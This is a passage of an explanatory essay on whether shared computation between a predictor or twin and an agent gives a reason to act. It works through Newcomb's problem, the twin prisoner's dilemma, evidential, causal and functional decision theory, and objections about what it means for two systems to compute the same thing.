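# Whether Shared Computation Between a Predictor and an Agent Can Give a Reason to Act

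## Newcomb's problem, the twin's dilemma and the question they raise

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. One of its open questions concerns decisions that something else also reaches by carrying out the same calculation. A predictor may have worked through an accurate model of you before you chose, or a copy of you may be running your program in another room. The other result will match your decision, although neither affects the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, and both add 6,288 to 1,048, both will show 7,336. Philosophers disagree about whether such a match can give you a reason to choose one action over another, and they have mostly argued about it through two imaginary cases, Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma.

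### The two cases

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers. You face two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has forecast such choices with 99% accuracy has already predicted yours and left. She put the million in the closed box if and only if she predicted that you would one-box.

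| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split about evenly over which choice it is, and many on each side think the other side is being silly.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma two people choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the result of joint cooperation to the result of joint defection. The twin version adds that the other player reasons exactly as you do. You sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and each of you knows that the other will weigh the same considerations in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares use these payoffs:

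| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, twin gets $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000, twin gets $0 | $1,000 each |

In the twin's dilemma, you care only about your own money. Some versions make the twins more alike than others. In the purest version, from Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?*, you are a deterministic computer program. The authorities copy you perfectly, give you and the copy identical inputs, and keep you so far apart that not even a signal at the speed of light could pass between you before you have both chosen.

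Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same problem. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. As in Newcomb's problem, each can take the thousand or leave it, and his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. In Newcomb's problem, however, the million depends on a prediction that the agent himself will leave the thousand, rather than on what a partner does.

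Lewis closes that gap in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. No one even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could have justified one. The simplest such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of his predicament and watching whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or a set of marks on paper. It could also be another human being facing the same choice, and the most readily available one is the other prisoner. The condition for getting the million in Newcomb's problem is then the same as in the prisoner's dilemma.

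José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that treating the prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem removes the outcomes that make the dilemma puzzling. A prisoner who is sure that his partner will match him can hardly worry about being the only one to cooperate. But even if the case no longer counts as a prisoner's dilemma, the twin's predicament still resembles Newcomb's problem. Lewis concluded from this resemblance that Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed as a fantasy, since prisoner's dilemmas are common. In a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, Spencer adds that realistic versions might also arise in monetary policy and first-past-the-post elections.

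The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the cooperative answer "superrationality" in essays he collected in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). A superrational player assumes that a problem that looks the same to every player has a single rational answer, and that the other players are rational enough to find it. She therefore expects everyone to choose alike, compares only the outcomes in which everyone does, and cooperates. She assumes that the players share a standard of reasoning, but she need not think that any of them is her copy. Lewis pointed out that two players' choices will match just as well if both are prone to the same irrationality.

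### Expected utility, dominance and two rules for choosing

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome; in the cases above, dollar amounts serve as utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each. One act dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every possible state of the world. The principle of dominance is that you should not choose an act that another act dominates.

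Dominance reasoning can mislead, as in an example from Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, in which a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying means missing out on fun, and has a utility of 1 if she passes and −8 if she fails. Not studying lets her have fun, and has a utility of 5 if she passes and −2 if she fails. Not studying is therefore better whether she passes or fails, but this comparison wrongly treats passing and failing as fixed while she varies the act. If her credence that she will pass is 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

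So dominance reasoning is sound only if the states are independent of the acts, but "independent" has more than one meaning. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning of the act would not change your credence in the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on it. In the student's case the two tests agree, because studying both raises the probability of a pass and helps to cause one. In Newcomb's problem they give different answers, and each test leads to a different theory of rational choice.

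Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. Write Cr for credence and U for utility, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the possible states, exactly one of which is actual. The value of an act A is then

EUₑ(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Sᵢ | A) × U(A and Sᵢ)

where Cr(Sᵢ | A) is your credence in the state on the assumption that you perform the act.

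Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Here the states K₁, K₂ and so on must be ones on which the act has no influence, and the weights are your plain credences in them:

EU꜀(A) = Σᵢ Cr(Kᵢ) × U(A and Kᵢ)

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* is the usual source for the evidential formula. Allan Gibbard and William Harper contrasted the two kinds of expected utility in a 1978 paper, and much of the later debate over Newcomb's problem starts from that contrast.

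By the time you choose, nothing you do can alter what the closed box contains. A causal decision theorist therefore gives "the closed box is full" one and the same probability, p, whichever act she is assessing:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the value of p. If you think the box is only 1% likely to be full, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000; at 99%, the figures are $990,000 and $991,000. The same calculation favours defecting against the twin, with p as the probability that the twin cooperates.

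An evidential decision theorist uses a different probability of a full box for each choice, rather than a single p. Your taking one box is strong evidence that the predictor foresaw it and filled the closed box, so the box is far more likely to be full if you one-box, and one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff.

Lewis worked out how accurate the predictor must be for the two rules to conflict. Let *a* be your credence that the prediction is right, given that you take the thousand, and *b* your credence that it is right, given that you leave it. Write T for the value of the thousand and M for the value of the million. By the evidential formula, leaving the thousand is worth *b*M and taking it is worth (1 − *a*)M + T. Leaving it is better exactly when the average of *a* and *b* exceeds (1 + T/M)/2. If value is proportional to money, T/M is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.5005. A predictor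 who is barely better than a coin toss is then enough to make the rules conflict, and so is a fellow prisoner who resembles you only a little.

### What counts as a reason to act

In philosophy, a reason to act is a fact that counts in favour of an act. For example, the fact that it is raining is a reason to take an umbrella. Other facts may outweigh a reason, so it need not settle what to do.

Reasons to act differ from reasons to believe. If your twin reasons exactly as you do, your cooperation is an excellent reason to believe that the twin is cooperating too. This doesn't settle whether the match between you is also a reason to cooperate. Schwarz describes a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Causal decision theorists can agree that her silence would be good news about what her partner will do, but they deny that this gives her a reason to stay silent.

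A reason for an act is also distinct from the merit of having a certain character. Newcomb's predictor enriches people whom she expects to take one box, so it is profitable to be that kind of person. If someone offered you a binding commitment to one-box before the predictor made her forecast, you would have a good reason to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even a causal decision theorist would accept, since committing then helps to cause the box to be full. It does not follow that you have any reason to leave the thousand if you have made no such commitment and the boxes are already in front of you. Carlsmith illustrates this with a being who pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio. The belief might be worth acquiring, but it would still be false.

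The argument from shared computation is supposed to give a reason for the act itself. Carlsmith thinks the case for cooperating with a perfect copy does this, because it works equally well whether the agent hears it before or after the copying, and it does not appeal to the benefits of a cooperative disposition.

### The argument in four steps

Your decision function is the function that maps your information and goals to an act, and your reasoning computes its output. The argument applies to Newcomb's problem as follows.

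1. The predictor's model of you computes the same thing that you do: the value of your decision function for the situation you are in.
2. A function has only one value for a given input. So the model's output and yours agree of necessity, provided that both computations run correctly.
3. So what the predictor did depends, in some sense, on what you decide.
4. So you should take that dependence into account in deciding.

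The same argument applies to the twin's dilemma, with the twin in place of the predictor and her model. Someone who accepts every step will ignore the cells of the table in which she and her twin choose differently. She will compare a million each if both cooperate with a thousand each if both defect, and she will cooperate.

Causal decision theorists can grant the first two steps. Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the two prisoners are or how certain they are of deciding alike, because he thinks his partner would rat on him or not regardless of what he did. This denies step 3, if "depends" means that the other choice would have been different had yours been different. A causal theorist who accepts a looser meaning of "depends" will instead reject step 4, insisting that only what an act causes bears on whether to do it.

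Evidential decision theorists accept the advice in step 4 but do not need step 3 to reach it, because they count your act as a reason if it is evidence of what the predictor did. For them, any correlation between the two is enough, with or without shared computation, if it remains after you take into account everything else you know about your situation.

Other writers accept step 3 and try to say what kind of dependence it involves. Leslie (1991) imagines a double in the other half of the universe who throws a stone whenever he does. He says that he "quasi-causes" the double's throw, and that this is not true causation but is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Carlsmith describes the dependence as control over events that you do not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the predictor's behaviour and yours both "subjunctively depend" on the function that you both compute,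 and they base a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), on this relation.

People in any of these camps might doubt the first two steps. Step 1 is true of Carlsmith's copied program by construction. It may not be true of Newcomb's predictor, because the story doesn't say how she predicts. She might go by your age, profession or past choices without computing anything that you compute. Step 2 is hard to deny for a mathematical function, but people and machines are physical and can make errors. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a cosmic ray may strike a calculator and that a predictor's model may be imperfect, but they think such errors weaken the connection between the two outputs without destroying it.

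### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, included the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" Of 1,785 respondents, 714 skipped it or said that they were not familiar enough with the problem. Among the remaining 1,071, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.)

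Specialists lean much further towards two boxes. *2020 PhilPapers Survey results*, a breakdown of the same survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that 73% of decision theorists favour two boxes and 21% favour one. Only 48 decision theorists answered, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few stray answers. The survey doesn't show whether specialists understand the arguments better or whether people who find the causal arguments convincing are more likely to enter the field. The question also didn't describe the predictor's method, so respondents could have chosen two boxes because they reject any dependence without causation, or because they doubt that the predictor computes what the agent computes.

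## When two systems compute the same thing

The argument's first step is that the predictor's model computes the same thing you do. A brain, a computer chip and a page of notes are very different objects, so it isn't obvious what it means for them to compute the same thing. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that most predictors would not share your computation, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether the others do.

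### From a machine to a number

A calculator adding 6,288 to 1,048 can be described at four levels. It is a physical object in which pressing the keys changes voltages and lights up parts of a display. It runs a program, a list of instructions for turning the two numbers into a third. The program computes a function, which pairs every possible input with a value, and here the function is addition. For the input 6,288 and 1,048, the value is 7,336.

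Many programs can compute the same function. To add 6,288 and 1,048, one calculator might add the digits column by column from the right. Another might add 1,000 to 6,288 to get 7,288 and then add 48. A third might count up 1,048 steps from 6,288. The same program can also run on many kinds of object, such as a silicon chip, a set of brass gears or a clerk with a pencil. An object *implements* a program if its physical states, read according to some code, follow the program's steps. When you make a decision, the object is your brain, the program is your way of reasoning, the function is your decision function and its value is the act you choose.

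Two systems can show the same value without having anything relevant in common. A calculator shows 7,336 when someone adds 6,288 and 1,048, and a device that only doubles numbers shows 7,336 when someone enters 3,668. Both results are necessary truths, so if both devices work properly, their outputs had to match. But the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 isn't why the doubling device shows 7,336. Any two correct calculations necessarily agree or necessarily disagree, so necessity alone can't identify the matches that matter for the argument. The two systems must also be computing the same thing, though they don't have to compute the same function for every input. A calculator that breaks down on sums above 10,000 still gives the same answer as an ordinary one for this sum, because both are adding the same numbers.

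Two calculators that add the same two numbers show the same answer because both do the arithmetic correctly, and they don't need a shared history to agree. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same events. But they also imagine someone finding two working calculators on different sides of the universe, and suggest that humans and aliens might have discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. Those calculators would agree just as reliably. History explains why each device adds and why someone entered those numbers. Given those facts, the match follows from arithmetic. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the Parisian buyer had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

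The example shows that agreement doesn't require a common cause, but most versions of Newcomb's problem and the twin's dilemma do contain one, because someone scanned your brain or copied your program. A causal decision theorist can say that the copying explains why you and your copy match. It does explain why you reason alike, but to find out which act you will both choose, someone has to work through the reasoning or prove something about it.

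### Five ways to predict a choice

A predictor could forecast your choice in at least five ways. The table starts with the method most closely tied to your reasoning.

| Method | What the predictor does | Logical correlation? |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, same input | Runs an exact copy of you in an exact copy of your situation | Yes |
| Different program, same function | Follows other instructions that lead to the same act for every input | Yes |
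| Proof | Examines your program and proves what its output will be, without running it | Yes, if representing your function counts as well as computing it |
| Rough model | Runs a simplified version of your reasoning | Only if the model keeps whatever decides your choice |
| Statistical regularity | Looks up how people of your age or nationality tend to choose | No |

If the last step of a program doubles a whole number, you can prove that its output will be even without running it. A predictor might prove in a similar way that you will take one box. If her method of proof is sound, her prediction cannot be wrong. But her program does not compute your decision function, since it takes a description of a program as input and outputs a theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence as holding between two systems that compute the same function, which seems to exclude her. Yet they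 also say that even the ordinary Newcomb predictor does not literally implement the agent's function and only has an accurate representation of it. So they must intend representation to count, and a sound proof is at least as good a guide to a function's value as a mental model.

A rough model can leave out a lot and still get the answer right. If your taste in music doesn't affect how many boxes you take, the model can ignore it. The same model might fail on a closer decision, where a small consideration it omits determines the choice.

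A record of your past choices can be more than statistical evidence about what you will do now. Suppose the predictor has watched you play 100 earlier rounds and forecasts that you will do whatever you did most often. Those earlier choices were outputs of your decision function. If you reason the same way each time and treat every round alike, they are as closely tied to today's choice as a simulation would be. The tie weakens if you have changed your mind since, or if you consider the running total.

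### Rice's theorem

Even if you have the complete text of your own program and the predictor's, no method of checking whether they compute the same function works for all programs. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly report for every program whether it has the property. Computing the same function as your program is such a property.

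The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Let *f* be your decision function and let P be any program with some input. We can write a new program that runs P, ignores the result and then computes *f*. This new program computes *f* only if P finishes, because otherwise it never gives an output. A reliable test of whether a program computes *f* would therefore also determine whether P finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

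Rice's theorem rules out a general test for whether two programs compute the same function, but there can still be a fact about whether they do, and people can prove it for particular pairs. For instance, programmers can show that two quite different sorting methods always return the same list. If there are finitely many possible inputs and both programs must stop within a fixed time, one can in principle try every input, though there may be too many to try in practice. The argument from shared computation also requires agreement only in the situation at hand, and a predictor who runs an exact copy of you to the end doesn't need an equivalence test. The theorem matters more for you, as the agent, because you cannot expect any method to find every system that computes your decision function in an unfamiliar form. You will therefore sometimes be unsure whether a system does.

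### Predictors who know only your nationality

The first objection to shared computation in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) concerns predictors who use statistics. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only whether you are Scottish or English. Or she might paint a box in your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle not to pick it up. Either method lets her do better than chance without running or representing your algorithm, and that is enough to create a Newcomb problem. MacAskill concludes that FDT would recommend two-boxing in the great majority of Newcomb problems, because it counts only correlations that come from shared computation. Yet the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for accepting FDT.

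Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, suggested that FDT's defenders could simply accept this result, and several replies to the published essay do. One points out that if you are Scottish and take both boxes, the predictor will still have expected you to take one, because you will still be Scottish. Another reply allows for a weak connection. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shapes how they reason about boxes. If you are one of them and your reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs might have too, but a 10% shift may be too small to change what the predictor expects of Scots.

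MacAskill answers that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. This is a fair objection to using shared computation to defend one-boxing in general. It is a weaker objection to the argument about shared computation itself, which applies to copies and simulations and not to the example of the Scots. Someone who favors one-boxing against any reliable predictor, whatever her method, is not relying on shared computation and is most likely moved by the evidence that the act provides.

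### From a physical cause to a predictor

In his next objection, MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people likely to one-box and also, by a separate route, puts money in the closed box. The link between one-boxing and the money is a mere statistical regularity, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent notices the condition, infers that you will one-box and puts the money in the box. MacAskill presumes that FDT's defenders will now recommend one-boxing, and he asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through an agent. He also considers a series of cases in which the physical process becomes slightly more complicated and more like a predictor at each step. FDT's advice must change somewhere in the series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

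One reply rejects the presumption about the agent who notices the condition. If the condition was there before you began to reason, and would have been there whatever you concluded, then her forecast depends on the condition rather than on your conclusion, and FDT still recommends taking both boxes. The recommendation depends on whether your decision function helps to determine the forecast, and it may not, even when the forecaster is an agent.

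Several of MacAskill's critics also say that sudden switches are normal in any theory that compares values. If one hotel raises its price a penny at a time, at some point you will switch to the other. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because the two hotels are almost equally good when you switch, so the last penny makes little difference to how well off you are. But if computing your function were all-or-nothing, the value of one-boxing could jump by nearly a million dollars between neighbouring cases in MacAskill's series.

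The leap disappears if the connection comes in degrees. Let *q* be your credence that the forecast comes from a correct computation of your decision function. Otherwise, suppose, something unrelated to your reasoning settles it, and the closed box is full with probability *r*. For someone who accepts the rest of the argument, the two options are worth

One-boxing: $1,000,000 × (*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

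Two-boxing: $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*)*r* + $1,000

One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 0.001. If the unrelated process is a fair coin, the predictor's accuracy at *q* = 0.001 is 0.5005, which is also Lewis's threshold for evidential decision theory.

This deals with uncertainty about how the predictor works. MacAskill could reply that you might know every physical detail of a case in the middle of his series and still not know what to do. *q* would then have to measure how far the process counts as computing your function, rather than your ignorance of the details, and his last objection questions whether any such measure exists.

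### The calculator with reversed signs

MacAskill thinks that what a physical process computes depends on how someone interprets it. A foreign calculator might be exactly like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign where you would expect none, and no minus sign where you would expect one. For 6,288 + 1,048 it shows −7,336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the machine adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the result, so it runs a different algorithm from an ordinary calculator. But if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign, the two machines run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is correct. If he is right, whether the predictor ran your algorithm is also a matter of interpretation, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice.

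This objection resembles an older one in the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, which is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, A, B, A. A rock changes slightly from moment to moment, so over the same period it passes through seven distinct physical states. If we label the rock's first, third, fifth and seventh states "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar. *Computation implementation cognition* points out that if such claims were true and having a mind were a matter of running the right program, a rock would have a mind and a single brain would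 implement infinitely many different minds.

The consequences for decision theory would be just as strange. If the rock implements your decision function, perhaps it depends on your decision as much as your twin does. MacAskill gives the example of a process in the American economy that happened to have the same structure as your algorithm. To suppose that your algorithm had a different output, you would have to suppose that the economy went differently too.

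Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails for two main reasons. The labels "A" and "B" stand for arbitrary collections of physical states that have nothing in common. More importantly, the labels describe only what the rock actually did, while an automaton's table also covers transitions that don't occur on a given run. Nothing about the rock ensures that it would have followed the table in other circumstances. A working calculator, by contrast, would have shown the right answer if you had pressed different keys.

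Chalmers found that this causal requirement was still too weak, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial that can stay in any of several positions would satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore proposed that the automaton's states should have many separate components, each corresponding to a distinct part of the physical system, and that the parts should affect one another as the rules require. Few objects meet this condition for a complicated program. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* adds that the mapping must be simple compared with the computation it describes. If any mapping were allowed, a list of consecutive whole numbers would "implement" every program, with each number standing for one step. That mapping would itself write out the computation, so the numbers would contribute nothing.

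Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim. He argued that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton executing a program, meaning the series of states in one particular run. He was writing about the mind, where it may be reasonable to doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances affects what it experiences now. But a trace can't help predict a choice. To match the states of a wall with the steps of your reasoning, someone must already know the steps, and they could just as easily match the wall with reasoning that ends in the opposite choice.

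These constraints rule out rocks and walls, and probably the economy as well. They do not settle what the foreign calculator computes, because both interpretations are simple and under either one it would respond correctly to any other sum. A defender of the argument has to say that the choice between them does not matter.

The best reason for saying so is that you can infer either calculator's output from the other's, whichever interpretation you prefer. A comment on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong (2026)*, an essay that renews MacAskill's objections, makes this point with an example. You are a program written in C, and you sit in a red room. Your twin sits in a blue room and is written in a variant of C in which capital and small letters have swapped meanings. You can prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does, and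 that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout your reasoning leaves it just as valid. It follows that the twin will make the same decision as you, whatever you decide.

The example suggests that the argument doesn't need to settle whether two algorithms are "really" the same. An anti-twin runs your program and then does the opposite. If you cooperate, it defects and you get nothing. If you defect, it cooperates and you get $1,001,000. You would do better to defect whether you describe it as running your algorithm in a reversed notation or as running a different algorithm. You need to know which physical act goes with each output of your decision function. In Newcomb's problem, you can learn this from the predictor's behaviour, since she fills the box in response to some outputs of her model and not others.

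### How alike two reasoners must be

The examples so far have involved copies, translations and simple reversals, but most pairs of reasoners are less alike. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) describe a twin who runs "a close approximation" of your algorithm. They acknowledge that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of similarity between algorithms, which they leave for later work.

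*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay from 2026, doubts that anyone could supply a criterion for when two systems compute the same thing. It asks whether changing the author's algorithm would change his brother's, or whether changing one version of Claude would change the next. Measuring how often the two reasoners choose alike would give an answer, but functional decision theory (FDT) would then lose its distinctive content. Suppose that the predictor checks only whether you have a gene that is common among two-boxers. Learning that your algorithm outputs "one box" would make you more confident that you lack the gene, so a purely statistical measure would count this as a reason to one-box. FDT is supposed to ignore such correlations. The essay concludes that no non-statistical measure of similarity is available, and that FDT therefore gives no advice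 unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

That conclusion goes too far, because the translated twin is not an exact copy and one can still prove that it will match you. But such proofs are unavailable even for some reasoners who are much more alike than brothers. Counting the inputs on which two functions agree would not help much either, since two reasoners might agree about nearly everything but differ over the choice they face. A more promising measure is how much assuming that you will choose a certain act helps you work out what the other reasoner will do. That could vary by degrees, and it would depend on what you have already worked out, so it could not be a fact about the two algorithms alone.

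Without such a measure, the argument covers very few cases. According to a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, this leaves a "Self-FDT" that reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code.

### A practical test of equivalence

A "pragmatic" version of FDT that appeared in July 2026 uses a practical test for equivalence instead of trying to define when two algorithms are the same. It treats them as equivalent if someone can actually find a way to relabel the inputs and outputs of one so that it behaves like the other. The relabelling may cover only part of what the two algorithms do. In the twin's dilemma, for example, it is enough to establish that both players will cooperate or both will defect.

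The agent first works out what causal decision theory recommends and how much she can expect from it. She then looks for processes that are probably equivalent to her own decision-making. For each one, she calculates what she could gain by choosing an output, assuming the other process will have the corresponding output, while allowing for the possibility that the two aren't equivalent. If none of these options improves on the causal recommendation, she follows it.

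She finds equivalences with the ordinary methods of programmers and scientists. Identical code on two machines is an easy case, apart from hardware faults and timing differences. With two unfamiliar programs, she can try a wide range of inputs and look for one on which their outputs differ. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can run randomised trials to find out whether the forecasts follow people's decisions or only a trait correlated with them. She would take both boxes against the predictor who uses nationality or a gene, because no one has ever seen a person's genes vary with what that person decides. She would also ignore the American economy until someone showed her an equivalence she could use.

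This proposal answers much of MacAskill's worry about arbitrary interpretations, because a mapping that no one can construct without first doing the whole computation would fail the test. But it also makes equivalence depend partly on the agent's abilities. Two people in the same situation could rationally choose differently because one had found an equivalence that the other had missed. That seems acceptable in a theory of how to decide with limited knowledge, but it means that the proposal is not an account of what makes two computations the same.

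Tests can show that another process reliably matches your decisions, but they don't explain why its computing the same thing as you should affect what you do. Causal decision theorists already accept that such a match is possible.

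## The view that evidence is enough

Evidential decision theorists say such a match should affect what you do because it makes your act evidence of what the predictor or the copy did. They need only your credence that the closed box is full, given each act. They don't have to explain what makes two computations the same, or in what sense a predictor's model depends on a mathematical function.

### Newcomb's problem by the evidential formula

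Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Your credence that the closed box is full should then be 0.99 if you take one box and 0.01 if you take both:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

(Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in one passage, but this is a slip, and they give the correct figure soon afterwards.)

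If the predictor's accuracy is *x*, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000*x* and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*x*. The two are equal when *x* is 50.05%, which is Lewis's threshold. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith imagines a long-dead great-grandfather who left the boxes in the attic and whose predictions are right 80% of the time. The evidential formula still favours one-boxing, by $800,000 to $201,000, although Carlsmith admits that he feels a stronger pull towards taking both boxes in this case.

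The evidentialist's formula for expected utility doesn't include the predictor's method. Your credence that she predicted correctly might be 0.99 because she ran a copy of you, proved a theorem about your program, or tested you for a gene that is common among one-boxers. If you don't know whether you have the gene, your choice is evidence about it, so an evidentialist will take one box in all three cases.

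But she will not do so for every statistical regularity. With MacAskill's predictor, you already know whether you are Scottish or English, so your choice gives you no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

The view that evidence is enough doesn't require asking where a correlation comes from, which is an advantage if the alternatives rely on obscure concepts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that probabilistic independence has a precise definition, whereas philosophers have long argued about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to banish the word "cause" from philosophy. Dependence on a mathematical function is even less well understood than causation.

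### Arguments for evidential decision theory

Carlsmith cites Paul Christiano's "simple argument for EDT", from *EDT vs CDT* (2018), to support comparing acts by the utility you would actually expect if you performed them. Suppose you face your exact copy in the twin's dilemma and are initially 99% confident that it will defect. The causal formula holds that probability fixed and values cooperating at only $10,000. But if you cooperate, so will your copy, and you will get a million dollars. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from cooperating, so it is odd to base a decision on it.

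A causal decision theorist can reply that causal expected utility is meant to compare acts while holding fixed everything outside your control, not to forecast outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, but they admit that this contrast between the two theories doesn't make EDT look irrational.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends EDT as the simpler theory. In his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he argues that CDT's advice is never better than EDT's and is sometimes worse. If so, beliefs about causes complicate decision theory without any benefit.

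Ahmed and Huw Price also defend an argument that Lewis called "Why ain'cha rich?". People who take one box get more on average than people who take two, and everyone can see this in advance, so CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option. Causal theorists answer that two-boxers never had the chance to get more than a thousand. Schwarz compares two-boxers to dark-haired people in a game that pays a million to blondes who press the button marked "blonde" and a thousand to dark-haired people who press "dark". Those who press "blonde" are nearly always richer, but this gives a dark-haired player no reason to press it. An evidentialist can accept this, because a player who knows her hair colour learns nothing about it by pressing a button, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem does not know what is in the closed box.

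Frank Arntzenius replied in 2008 with a case in which EDT seems to make people poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, while a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an oracle tells you whether you will win the bet. Whichever answer it gives, you would do better with a bet on the Red Sox. EDT therefore seems to recommend the Red Sox every time, which loses an average of 70 cents a game, when always betting on the Yankees would gain 70 cents.

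Ahmed and Price criticised both the peculiar kind of prediction and the appeal to long-run results. Carlsmith adds that you can work out who will win the game from the oracle's message and your choice together. If you know that you will lose and you are about to back the Red Sox, then the Yankees will win, so you should back them instead. But then you would win, contrary to what the oracle told you, so you never reach a stable choice.

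### Managing the news

Lewis objected in 1981 that evidential decision theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" and approves of hiding from bad news. In Newcomb's problem, leaving the thousand gives you welcome evidence that the million is in the box, but does nothing to put it there.

EDT can even recommend paying to avoid information. An evidentialist who saw what was in the closed box before choosing would take both boxes whatever she saw, because her choice would no longer be evidence about the contents. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the closed box empty, so the evidentialist would pay the predictor not to reveal the contents. Isaacs and Levinstein don't regard this as the worst kind of news management, since the payment at least prevents a choice that the agent already expects to regret.

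Carlsmith replies to Lewis that there is nothing wrong with managing news about things you can influence, as someone does when they work hard to get a promotion. It is also surprisingly hard to manage news about anything else. If you are 70% confident that your candidate lost yesterday's election and you write "Favoured candidate wins" across the newspaper, you should still be 70% confident that they lost.

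In a less obvious example from Ahmed, you wake up with no working clock and wonder whether to run to work. Most people who run to work are already late, but many of them run because they know they are late. You don't know the time, so once you have considered any vague sense you have of it, your running is no further evidence that you are late, and EDT permits it.

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of Lewis's charge because, as Isaacs and Levinstein note, FDT also recommends one-boxing, without managing the news. To support the charge, a critic needs a case in which an act really changes what you should believe about something but is plainly pointless.

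### The smoking lesion

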